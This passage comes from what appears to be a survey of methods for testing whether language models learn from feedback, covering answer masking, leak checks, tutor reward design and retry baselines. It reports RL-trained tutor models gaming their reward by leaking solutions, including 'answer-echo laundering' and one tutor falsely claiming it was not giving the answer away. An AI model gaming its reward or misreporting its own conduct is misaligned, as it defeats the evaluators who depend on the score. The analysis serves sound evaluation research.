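The target is an estimate. Jiang and colleagues refer to their error analysis for the calculation but give no formula there. Most likely, the target counts every problem as solvable except those whose failure they attributed to poor feedback or a flawed item. If so, the distance from the target is just the number of failures labelled as resistance, and the target adds no independent evidence.

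The error analysis therefore carries most of the weight. OpenAI's o4-mini read the first five rounds of each failed conversation, along with the best available reference solution, and chose a cause. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, the results on four tasks were:

| Task | What the teacher had | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Answer and solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |
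| GPQA | Answer and solution | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Answer only | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | Answer only | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Resistance is the most common label on every task, but poor feedback is also fairly common when the teacher has no worked solution. In one law question, the teacher led the solver away from the answer by insisting that an insurer's duty to pay depended on the customer's premiums, when the correct theory was that the duty was independent. Some of the percentages rest on very few cases. The GPQA figures are consistent with six and one out of seven cases, and only a handful of AIME problems remained unsolved.

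Two annotators independently classified 50 sampled errors from each task to check the labels. o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same samples. The labels are therefore consistent, but this doesn't show whether the mask removed something the solver needed. o4-mini had no category for information lost to masking. An over-masked message might count as poor feedback, since that category includes feedback "too vague or generic to be helpful". But o4-mini also had the reference solution, and "divide 60 by [masked]" looks like a clear instruction to a reader who knows the solution. Annotators who knew the solution would tend to make the same mistake.

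Jiang and colleagues also verified that solvers don't try to predict the "[masked]" placeholder. This rules out one way masking could disrupt a reply, but a solver can still lack the number that the placeholder replaced.

Some of the paper's examples of resistance are weaker than others. One question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, with rice, wheat, barley and millet as the options. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The feedback advised it to find the crop that actually started the revolution, and Scout chose wheat again. This message contains no placeholder because the teacher left out the crop's name on its own. For a question of fact, the missing information is often the answer, so feedback that follows the rules can hardly supply it. Scout's choice was also defensible, and the stored answer may be wrong, since historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Norman Borlaug's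 work on wheat in Mexico.

A geometry example is much more convincing. The problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Scout treated these points as a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. The feedback explained that the boundary consists of slanted lines, the perpendicular bisectors between the centre and the corners. Scout wrote that it had updated its approach, then described a square and answered 1/4 again. The correct answer is 1/2, and the feedback left out nothing essential. In more than 95% of cases across all tasks, solvers wrote that they understood the feedback.

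Hexadecimal multiplication is also evidence against over-masking as a general explanation, because the solvers received nearly the whole calculation and still stayed below 20%. But this looks more like inability than resistance to feedback, since a model that can't reliably add in base 16 will fail even if it accepts correction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback is also worse because models are weak at hexadecimal arithmetic, and say they lowered the target to reflect this.

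Jiang and colleagues found that solvers resisted feedback most when they were confident. To measure confidence, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by final answer and computed the entropy

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the estimated probability of each group of answers. H is zero when all the samples agree. The share of initially wrong answers that feedback corrected was near zero at low entropy and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher entropy. However, the solver had already read the feedback when it produced these samples. Low entropy can therefore mean that the feedback failed to change the answer, which is the behaviour that confidence is supposed to explain. A simpler measure, based on the average probability of the tokens in the initial answer, was a poor predictor of improvement.

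Models might also be copying their own mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that send commands (calls) to software tools. When a failed call and its error message stayed in the transcript, all six models became more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it token for token on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, and the content of the error message mattered little. Jiang and colleagues' prompts also contain every earlier wrong answer, so some of what looks like resistance could be copying. Their solvers are much larger and do different tasks, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

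Running the same problems without the mask would test its effect most directly, but Jiang and colleagues report no such control, and no later replication without the mask has been found. An unmasked run alone would also be hard to interpret, since solvers could copy the answer. A better comparison would add a version in which the harness masks the answer and an equal number of randomly chosen words. A sharp drop in accuracy would show that the solvers are sensitive to missing words and make over-masking a more plausible explanation for the plateau.

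### Elimination on multiple-choice questions

On a four-option question, "wrong" is itself a hint, and masking doesn't remove it. A solver that knows nothing but never repeats a choice will find the answer by the fourth attempt. With *n* options, its chance of success by attempt *k* is

P(k) = k / n, for k up to n

With four options, a model that guesses a different one each time has a 25% chance of finding the answer by the first attempt, 50% by the second, 75% by the third and 100% by the fourth. It could therefore get full marks on GPQA and MMLU without understanding any of the feedback. MMLU Pro has up to ten options, so guessing takes up to ten attempts.

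The solvers tended to stick to one or two choices instead of trying all four. After binary feedback, Maverick had still failed 28 of the 198 GPQA questions, although it could have solved every one by trying each letter in turn.

This is the best evidence that over-masking doesn't explain the GPQA plateau. Whatever the mask removed, the prompt still showed the solver its earlier answers and that each was wrong, which is all it needed to rule them out. The evidence is weaker on whether solvers learn from explanations. The prompt told solvers to reason step by step but didn't tell them to avoid letters they had already tried, so a solver that followed the same argument each time would keep giving the same answer.

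Jiang and colleagues then tried to prevent the repetition. Making the solver's outputs more random in each round barely helped. Next, they had the solver generate 25 answers per round and picked one at random from those it hadn't already tried, or from all 25 if none were new. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the target. On a four-option question, a solver that gave a new letter each round would reach the correct one within four rounds. If a question was still unsolved after ten, there must have been rounds in which none of the 25 samples gave a usable new letter.

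On multiple-choice questions, the improvement doesn't show that solvers made better use of the feedback, because the harness ruled out wrong options for them. Open questions are more informative, since ruling out one wrong number still leaves many others.

### Testing what a masked message still reveals

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a mask removed too much or too little. Test designers can search the masked text for remnants of the answer, or check whether another model can recover the answer from it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) did both with chess endgames. A model chose a move and explained it. Parfenova then masked the move in the explanation and asked a second model, the decoder, to name it.

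There were four masks. The light mask removed the chosen move and obvious labels for it. The strict mask also removed other chess notation, and the coordinate mask removed the names of squares. The maximal mask removed all of these, along with direct descriptions of moves and any mention of promotion, when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

An automatic detector found remnants in 34 of 60 explanations (56.7%) under each of the first three masks and in none under the maximal mask. The detector counts promotion language, which the three lighter masks keep on purpose, so the rate doesn't mean that 34 explanations still identified the move. The maximal mask deletes exactly the kinds of wording that the detector searches for, so the zero is weaker evidence that this mask works than it seems.

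The decoders provide a better test. On 50 puzzles, with three explanations each, they recovered the move this often:

| What the decoder reads | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |

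Most of the decoders' success with unmasked text came from reading the move directly. The strict and maximal masks gave almost the same results, so the promotion language that the detector flagged helped these decoders little. Replies without a readable move count as failures and were more common with masked text, but the gap remains when they are excluded. Among readable replies, Llama recovered 17.5% of moves under the maximal mask and 77.9% without a mask.

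How much a masked text reveals may also depend on which model reads it. On all 200 puzzles, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 38% to 40% of the moves from strictly masked explanations, compared with 6% to 10% for the other two decoders. GPT-4.1 mini had also written the explanations, so it may simply have preferred the same moves. A position-only result for GPT-4.1 mini would help settle this, but Parfenova ran that control only with Llama and Qwen.

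Parfenova warns that the maximal mask may also remove legitimate information. "The pawn will promote" explains a pawn move but also strongly hints at which move it is. Similarly, "divide 60 by 12" explains a solution and nearly gives the answer. The low recovery rates could mean that the explanations contained little beyond the move, or that the mask removed their substance too.

Feedback tests could also use explanations from other puzzles as a control. Llama did worse with an explanation from another puzzle than with the position alone. In a separate experiment, irrelevant explanations in two of the three styles tested made a model 16 to 18 percentage points less likely to rank the correct move among its top three. Misleading text can therefore be worse than none, and comparing a masked message only with no message could miss this.

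Masking can also show where a model got an answer. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, gave a tutor model the answer key to 1,000 GSM8K problems and had it write explanations as if it were working out the answers. They then cut each explanation off at several points and had the same model state the final answer. If the model could state it after reading only the first tenth, the explanation might have leaked the answer early.

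With the key still in its prompt, the model answered 99.7% of problems correctly after the first tenth of the explanation. It answered 99.8% correctly with no explanation at all, because it was reading the key. When Shen and colleagues hid the key and replayed the same text, accuracy after the first tenth fell to 12.6%, close to the 11.3% for explanations written without a key. The early parts of the explanations had therefore leaked almost nothing. Anyone who checks a feedback test for leaks this way needs to hide the teacher's private information from the checking model too.

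Hiding the key from the checking model doesn't undo the key's influence on the explanation. In another condition, Shen and colleagues gave the tutor a key that was one higher than the correct answer. The tutor's accuracy fell from 78.2% without a key to 61.3%, and 272 of its 387 wrong answers matched the false key. These results come from one small model writing single explanations, not holding conversations. Still, a wrong stored answer could mislead the teacher in a feedback test in the same way, and replacing that answer with "[masked]" would make the error harder to spot in the transcript.

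## Preventing leaks by the design of the test

Masking and filtering deal with a leak after the partner has written it. A designer can instead change the test so that a leaked answer is of little use or the partner has less to leak. The designer can test the student on a new problem with the partner's turns hidden, penalise the partner for giving the answer, keep the answer from the partner, or measure how far a model gets just by trying again. Much of the evidence comes from work on training tutors, because shortcuts to a high score soon show up when a model is trained to raise that score.

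### Why telling the answer raises the score

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, now called TutorRL, for training tutor models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward. A tutor (Qwen2.5-7B) and a student (Llama-3.1-8B) discuss a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns, and neither has the solution. The student then attempts the same problem eight times with the whole conversation in its prompt. The tutor's basic reward is the share of those attempts that are correct.

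The easiest way for the tutor to raise this reward is to write out the solution. In the snowball problem, "20 − 8 = 12 and 60 ÷ 12 = 5, so he needs 5 hours" could lead to eight correct student answers out of eight, even if the student had failed to account for the melting rate being per quarter of an hour. A hint about the melting rate might lead to only four.

To discourage telling, judge models read each conversation and reject it if the tutor gave too much away or taught badly in other ways, such as by lecturing. The reward is then

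r = (share of correct answers) − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

With no penalty (λ = 0), telling the student the answer earns 1 in this example and giving the hint earns 0.5. With λ = 0.25, telling still earns more, 0.75 to 0.5. The hint earns more only when λ exceeds 0.5, the difference between the two solve rates. That difference varies by problem and student, so no single penalty is right for all of them.

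Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried several penalties and tested each tutor on 500 new problems:

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor that leaked in nine out of ten conversations is the best of the six if judged only by solve rate. The student solved about 25% of such problems before tutoring and about 61% after working with this tutor. The tutor model itself solved 66% before training. One would expect these figures if the student mostly copied the tutor's solutions.

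The first increase in the penalty cut leaks by 64 points and the student's improvement by only 5. The tutor may have learned to teach, or it may have learned to help in ways the judge doesn't flag. The results don't change smoothly with λ, so differences of a few points between neighbouring settings may be chance. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned would measure learning better.

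### A new problem with the tutor's turns hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test at the end of the conversation. Their masked post-test has five steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the problem with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. It then solves this variant without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers keep the variant only if the two answers match.
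2. The student attempts the variant 16 times before any tutoring. The researchers reject variants that it solves more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate is more than 37.5 points from that of the original.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor doesn't have the solution.
4. The harness replaces every tutor turn with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's turns.
5. The student attempts the variant 16 more times with this masked conversation in its prompt.

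In one pair, the original problem is to find *m*² − 2*m* + 1, given that *m* is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. Since *m*² − 2*m* = 7, the answer is 8. The variant is to find *r*² − 5*r* + 10, given that *r* is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, and the same substitution gives 14. A student that wrote down the substitution can reuse it on the variant, where knowing the first answer doesn't help.

Masking all of the tutor's turns hides paraphrased answers that regex masking can miss, but it also removes the tutor's legitimate teaching. The student gets credit only for reasoning that it wrote down. Macina and colleagues defend this with research showing that people retain far less of what they read passively than of what they produce themselves. But people do retain some of what they read, so the test gives too little credit to a tutor whose clear explanation the student understood without writing anything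 down.

A leak can also remain in the student's replies. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and had the student repeat it, which Macina and colleagues call "answer-echo laundering". The mask removes the tutor's statement but leaves the student's copy, which can still help on the variant if it includes the method and not just a number.

### The normalised gain

The score compares the student's solve rate on the variant before tutoring (p_pre) and after it (p_post). Macina and colleagues use the normalised gain, a measure from physics education:

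gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre), if the student improved

gain = p_post − p_pre, if it did not

Suppose the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and in 10 of 16 afterwards. The rates are 0.25 and 0.625, so the gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. A rise from 12 to 14 out of 16 is also a gain of 0.5, despite adding only two correct answers. Without dividing by the possible improvement, a tutor could get only a low score on problems that the student already solves fairly often.

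Losses are not adjusted for how many points the student had left to gain. If the student falls from 12 to 6 out of 16, the score is −6/16, or −0.375. Dividing by the 4 points left to gain would make it −1.5, enough to cancel three gains of 0.5.

This unequal treatment slightly raises the average score of a tutor that has no effect. If a student goes from 8 to 10 correct answers in one conversation and from 8 to 6 in another, both by chance, the gains are +0.25 and −0.125, which average to about +0.06. Such swings are common, since a student with a true solve rate of 50% gets fewer than 6 or more than 10 right in about one test in five. Averaging over hundreds of problems reduces the noise but not the bias. The bias affects all tutors, so it matters more for judging whether a tutor helps at all than for comparing two tutors.

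### Two gates against telling

Macina and colleagues also set two pass-or-fail conditions, which they call gates. A judge model reads the conversation and votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. A conversation that fails either gate earns −0.2, however much the student improved. One that passes both earns the normalised gain. A positive gain is reduced if the tutor's replies or private reasoning are too long.

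The first gate requires the tutor to be factually correct. A transcript in the TutorRL paper shows why this is needed. The problem is to find what a calculator's square key would have given after someone pressed the square-root key by mistake and got 9. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor told the student that the answer was 81, added that it wasn't giving the answer away, and praised the student for repeating it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as an example of good guidance.

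The second gate forbids handing over the solution. A tutor fails if it does any of these:

- states the final answer before the student has
- names the key method before the student has attempted anything
- lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic

A hint phrased as a question still counts as telling if it contains the key step, as in "What do you get when you factor out x?" The factual gate also rejects tutors that ask the student to repeat what the tutor supplied, so it covers answer-echo laundering.

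The strictness of such rules has a large effect on leak rates. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without tutor training, leaked answers in 29.3% of conversations. Macina and colleagues report 93% for the same model, with the same student model and problems from the same collection. The two papers also used different tutor instructions and judges, so their definitions of a leak may not explain the whole gap. Leak rates from different papers are therefore not comparable.

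In TutorRL, revealing the solution raises the tutor's reward, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain. Under the masked post-test, revealing it brings no extra reward, so Macina and colleagues could use one fixed penalty for tutors of four sizes. The gates still didn't eliminate leaks. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, revealed the solution in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training. The three smaller ones did so in 25% to 32%.

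### Equal gains with twice as many leaks

Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor (4 billion parameters) with one part missing each time to find out what each part contributes. They also compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same point in MathDial, a collection of tutoring conversations. A model trained to rate teaching picked the better reply of each pair.

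| Training | Gain on the variant | Conversations with the solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain hardly changed. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains (0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27) overlap almost completely, while those for the leak rates are far apart. The student gained about as much from copying a solution as from working one out, so the tutor had no incentive to withhold solutions.

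If leaks no longer raise a score, the score can't be used to detect them. This is an advantage in a feedback test but a serious limitation in a tutoring test, which needs a separate measure of leakage.

The low leak rate without masking is misleading because 27% of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak anything. The model had used up its token limit on private reasoning. The other differences are more credible, but each row comes from a single training run, and the confidence intervals don't cover variation between runs. On Eedi, a second collection of tutoring conversations, the tutor trained without gates even did slightly better against human teachers than the full version (74.0% to 72.4%).

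The gain is also a weak measure of teaching quality. All the competent tutors scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still scored 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. Consistent with this, the untrained 4-billion-parameter tutor's student gained 0.10 even though 70% of the tutor's turns were empty. A tutor that never writes anything would be a useful control, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

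A test that ends after one problem can also discourage good teaching. After training, the largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of turns, up from 9.0%. But it stopped assigning independent work, because such work helps only on later problems.

### What the teacher is told

Feedback tests can limit leaks by restricting what the teacher knows. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher the solution or similar private information and tells it not to reveal the answer, as *Feedback Friction* does. A text search and a judge flagged leaks in 0.3% of cases on average. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) does the same for mathematics, but on programming tasks its teacher sees only public test cases and their results,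 which can show that a program fails without containing a corrected version.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, withhold the answer in their main experiment. They tested thirteen open-weight models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and paired every model as student with every model as teacher. Each student had up to ten attempts at problems from four sources:

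- Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems
- Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems
- Linguini, a language-puzzle task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard in which the model must learn new rules
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule for transforming coloured grids

The teacher still got some help on two of these. It saw test results on Codeforces and, on ARC-AGI-1, a report on errors in the submitted grid, which can reveal part of the answer.

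In a further experiment with four Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues varied what the teacher knew. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten attempts:

| Task | No answer | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 42.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Codeforces | 54.7% | not tested | 55.6% |
| Linguini | 15.1% | 33.1% | not tested |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30.3% | 32.8% | not tested |

Withholding the answer from the teacher lowers scores only slightly on three of the tasks. On Linguini, the average score more than doubled when teachers knew the answer, and accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. Teachers probably struggled to solve these puzzles and gave better advice once they knew the answer, but they may also have leaked it.

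Cupiał and colleagues checked for leaks on Omni-MATH and Linguini, with Gemma 4 26B as the student. A judge found leaks in at most 5% of messages for any teacher, and in fewer when the teacher didn't have the answer. However, a student that keeps failing gets nine messages. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. In the worst case, where every leak leads to a correct answer, students would solve 37% of the 80.5% of Linguini puzzles they otherwise failed. That is about 30 points, slightly more than the whole rise. Most teachers probably leaked less often, so leaks are unlikely to explain all of it, but they could explain part. A leak rate per episode would be more informative than a rate per message.

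A teacher that isn't given the answer can also solve the problem itself and pass on its solution. In one published ARC-AGI-1 conversation, the student knew that the output was a cross of four copies of a shape but rotated some of them incorrectly. The teacher listed the correct rotation for every arm of the cross, and the student solved the puzzle on its next attempt. Cupiał and colleagues present this as successful feedback, but the teacher's reply would probably fail Macina and colleagues' second gate because it supplied the whole missing rule.

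The weakest student, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, went from solving about 1% of the Codeforces problems to 21.3% with its best teacher. Here too, the teacher may have explained the solutions very well or dictated the programs, and the leak check didn't cover Codeforces.

### Retries as a baseline

Repeated attempts can raise a student's score through luck, corrected formatting or extra computation. A retry baseline gives the student the same number of attempts without advice, so the difference between the student's scores with and without advice is a better estimate of what the teacher's messages added.

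In Cupiał and colleagues' baseline, the student sees its previous attempt and an instruction to revise it and produce a corrected solution. The table compares the rise in accuracy from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points:

| Task | Retries alone | Student's own feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
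| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, retries alone produced more than half of the gain that students made with their best teacher, and nearly three quarters of the gain they made with an average one. The figures for the best teacher are somewhat too high because Cupiał and colleagues chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results, which favours teachers that happened to do well on these problems.

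A student model's gain can be misleading without a retry-only baseline. On Omni-MATH, GPT-OSS-120B gained 15.0 points with its best teacher and 14.3 with retries alone, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 40.8 with its best teacher and 15.2 with retries alone. Feedback therefore added less than one point for GPT-OSS-120B and more than 25 for Llama. Reporting only the 15.0-point gain would suggest that GPT-OSS-120B learned from feedback, when it gained nearly as much without any. Normalising the gain wouldn't solve this, because it adjusts for the starting score and not for the extra attempts.

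The baseline doesn't detect leaks, though. It contains no teacher, so a leaked answer raises only the score with feedback and makes the teacher's contribution look larger. Some of Llama's 25 points may therefore come from leaked answers rather than legitimate advice.

The baseline also has to run under the same conditions as the test. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles at the first attempt in the retry run and 53.3% in the run with its own feedback. The model had received no feedback at that point, so the two figures should be nearly equal. Something must have differed between the runs, perhaps the output format or a token limit. Excluding this model barely changes the average gains, but final accuracy on this task makes retries look worse than they are.

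Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to use feedback, and its average score on three tasks with a teacher rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Some of the improvement could come from more varied retries rather than better use of feedback, since in their examples the untrained model repeated the same wrong answer while the trained one tried something new. Running both models without a teacher would help separate the two explanations.

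Even the choice of retry baseline matters. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared several ways of giving small programming models up to eight attempts. In blind resampling, the model starts afresh each time without seeing its failed program. In other conditions, it sees that program with either real feedback from running it or a placebo. The gain from real feedback over the placebo was 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Seeing their own failed program harmed the two smaller models, whose solve rates were 6 to 7 percentage points lower with the placebo than with blind resampling.

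Cupiał and colleagues' students see their previous attempt whether or not they get feedback, so the comparison fairly tests what the teacher's message adds. It doesn't show that a conversation works better than ten fresh attempts. For small programming models it often may not, and fresh attempts involve no partner that could leak anything.

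## Refusals, clarifying questions and other turns without an answer

A feedback test starts with the whole problem, so the model can attempt an answer in every reply. When a test gives the task in pieces, many sensible replies contain no answer. If a user asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", the model should probably ask how many snowballs Jay wants. A harness for such conversations has to separate answers from other replies and decide how the other replies affect the score.

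### Seven classes of reply

Laban and Hayashi use seven classes, adapted from a scheme that Herlihy and colleagues proposed in 2024. A classifier (GPT-4o-mini) reads the full problem and the latest turn and picks one class. The examples below are possible replies to the first piece of the snowball problem:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attempt | A complete answer that the harness can copy out word for word | "Jay needs 3 hours." |
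| Clarification | One short, specific question | "How many snowballs does he want?" |
| Interrogation | Several questions | "How many does he want, and how fast does he make them?" |
| Discussion | Comments on the problem with no answer, specific question or refusal | "That depends on how quickly the snowballs pile up." |
| Hedging | Several answers based on different assumptions | "If he wants 20, about an hour. If he wants 60, about three." |
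| Refusal | Declines to answer and asks for nothing | "I can't say, because I don't have enough information." |
| Missing | An empty reply | (blank) |

The harness extracts and scores only answer attempts. After any other reply, the simulated user continues the conversation.

The refusal class includes replies from models that can't answer yet and from models that decline to answer, for instance because of safety training. Snowball problems rarely cause models to decline, so most refusals in this test are probably reasonable reactions to missing information. In a medical test, the same label would usually mean that the model declined.

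### Borderline replies

The reply "I can't work this out without the number of snowballs. How many does he want?" starts like a refusal, but the question makes it a clarification. Without the question it would be a refusal, although a human user would still know what to supply. Neither version affects the score here, but a test that penalised refusals would score them differently.

The classifier's instructions also require a clarification to have fewer than 100 words, so a reply that asks the same question after a long explanation is labeled a discussion. Models that write long replies will therefore seem to ask fewer questions than models that write short ones.

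The reply "He gains 12 an hour, so divide 60 by 12" contains everything except the final number. The classifier should label a reply as an answer attempt only if the user would have a final answer if the conversation ended there, so it should label this one as discussion. If a tutor gave the same reply, it could count as a leak.

Some wrong answers look like refusals. "Jay will never have 60, because they melt too fast" seems to reject the question, but it makes a claim that a scorer can check and mark wrong. "There's no way to tell", given after all five pieces, is a refusal, though it would be correct if the question had no answer.

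A reply may be empty because a provider's safety filter removed the text, which is in effect a refusal. It may also be empty because of a technical fault, or because the model used up its token limit on hidden reasoning. The transcript looks the same in each case, so the harness needs to record why the reply ended.

Whether a reply counts as a hedge or an attempt can decide the outcome of an episode. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the test to models that receive passages from a search system before each reply. In one conversation, the user wants to know when a *Real Housewives* series started. The series is set in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. That city is Atlanta, and the correct date is 7 October 2008.

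In the first turn, the user asks only when "a certain series" started. Llama 3.3 70B's reply is a request for details, but it ends with "Answer: Unknown" because the test requires an answer line. The classifier labels the reply a clarification. A harness that read only the answer line would have marked "Unknown" wrong.

When the user names the franchise, the model gives the dates for both New York and Atlanta and asks which city the user means. This reply is a hedge, but it ends with New York's date on the answer line, so the classifier labels it an attempt and the scorer marks it wrong. A scorer that searched the whole text would have found the correct date and recorded a success two turns early, before the user had mentioned the city or the state. The answer line prevented that undeserved credit, but it also forced the model to commit to a date while it was still asking a question.

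### What happens when a task arrives in pieces

Laban and Hayashi built their test from 600 tasks of six types:

- Python functions
- database queries
- commands for software tools
- grade-school mathematics problems
- captions for tables
- summaries of documents, with citations

For most tasks, GPT-4o proposed how to split the instructions, and the researchers reviewed and edited the pieces. The first piece stated the overall goal. Fifteen models then attempted each task ten times under three conditions: with the original instructions in one message, with all the pieces at once as a list, or with one piece at a time.

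GPT-4o-mini usually plays the user and picks the piece that best fits the conversation. If the tested model asks about something that no piece covers, the user replies with something like "I don't know" and reveals nothing. Nobody tells the tested model that more information will follow.

The paper's introduction reports that scores fell from 90% with the original instructions to 65% when models received them one piece at a time. Those figures fit the stronger models' mathematics results, but averages over the full results are lower. The table gives mean scores out of 100, calculated from the paper's figures for each model. Two models have no summary scores.

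| Task | Original instructions | All pieces at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Averaged over the six tasks, the score falls by 26 points, from about 66 to 39. The scores in the introduction are different, but the drop there is similar, at 25 points.

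To check whether splitting the instructions made the tasks harder, the researchers also gave models all the pieces at once in a list. Models kept 95.1% of their original score in this control, so the new wording explains little of the loss. However, before the main experiment, the researchers had dropped tasks on which preliminary runs with the list scored below 80% of the original. This removed badly split tasks, but it also made a high score in the control more likely.

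Models also became less consistent. For each task, Laban and Hayashi compared the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores with the 10th percentile. When models received the task in pieces, the 90th percentile fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models could often still solve a task on a good run but failed much more often on others.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even two pieces caused a loss. Document translation showed no such loss, probably because a model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones. Having several turns therefore lowers the score only when the new information changes the correct answer.

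The earlier conversation itself seems to cause some of the drop in scores. In another experiment, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message and the model got one more attempt. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. That was still 14 points below the 90.9 it scored when it received the list at the start, even though by the final message it had the same information and had already had extra attempts.

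Other researchers have found the same gap. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) repeats the comparison with five runs per task and attributes the gap to ambiguous user messages that models misread. *MAIGO* (2026), which trains models to do better in multi-turn conversations, also uses a fixed classifier to decide which turns to score.

### How often the harness makes mistakes

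Laban and Hayashi inspected a sample of conversations by hand. They report that the simulated user, the classifier or the extractor made an error in fewer than 5% of the conversations, and that an error disadvantaged the tested model in under 2%.

The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with their turn-by-turn results. The classifier chose the right class for 95.2% of turns. If its errors were independent, about 22% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.952⁵). The 5% is probably a share of turns, not conversations, unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few conversations.

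The 2% figure matters more because most classification errors are harmless. If the classifier labels a discussion as an attempt, the scorer marks it wrong and the conversation continues as it would have anyway. The model loses a success only if the classifier misses a correct attempt and the model doesn't repeat it. A miss on the last turn is the worst case because the model has no later turn in which to repeat the answer.

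The sample was small. The paper gives its size as 200 conversations in one place and 100 in another, so 2% is either four conversations or two. The true rate could easily be 5%, but even that would explain only a fifth of a 25-point fall.

### Which way the rules push the score

The scoring rules don't all favour the same condition:

| Rule | Effect on the multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| A turn without an answer doesn't end the episode | Little or none early on, because the next piece usually arrives anyway |
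| An episode with no correct attempt by the end fails | Lowers it for models that are still asking or refusing after the last piece |
| The model can make several attempts | Raises it, because the single-turn condition allows one |
| The episode ends at the first correct attempt | Raises it, because the model can't abandon a correct answer later |
| The user eventually reveals every piece | Raises it compared with conversations in which real users leave things out |

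A refusal on the first turn therefore costs only that turn, while the same refusal after the last piece costs the whole episode.

Extra attempts help less than they would in a feedback test, because the model usually makes the early ones without essential information. In the snowball problem, a model can only calculate 60 ÷ 20 and answer 3 hours until the user mentions melting. But one of the five pieces, which says that Jay is preparing for a fight with his sister, isn't needed for the answer. If the user leaves that piece until last, the model has everything it needs by the fourth turn and gets two chances to answer correctly.

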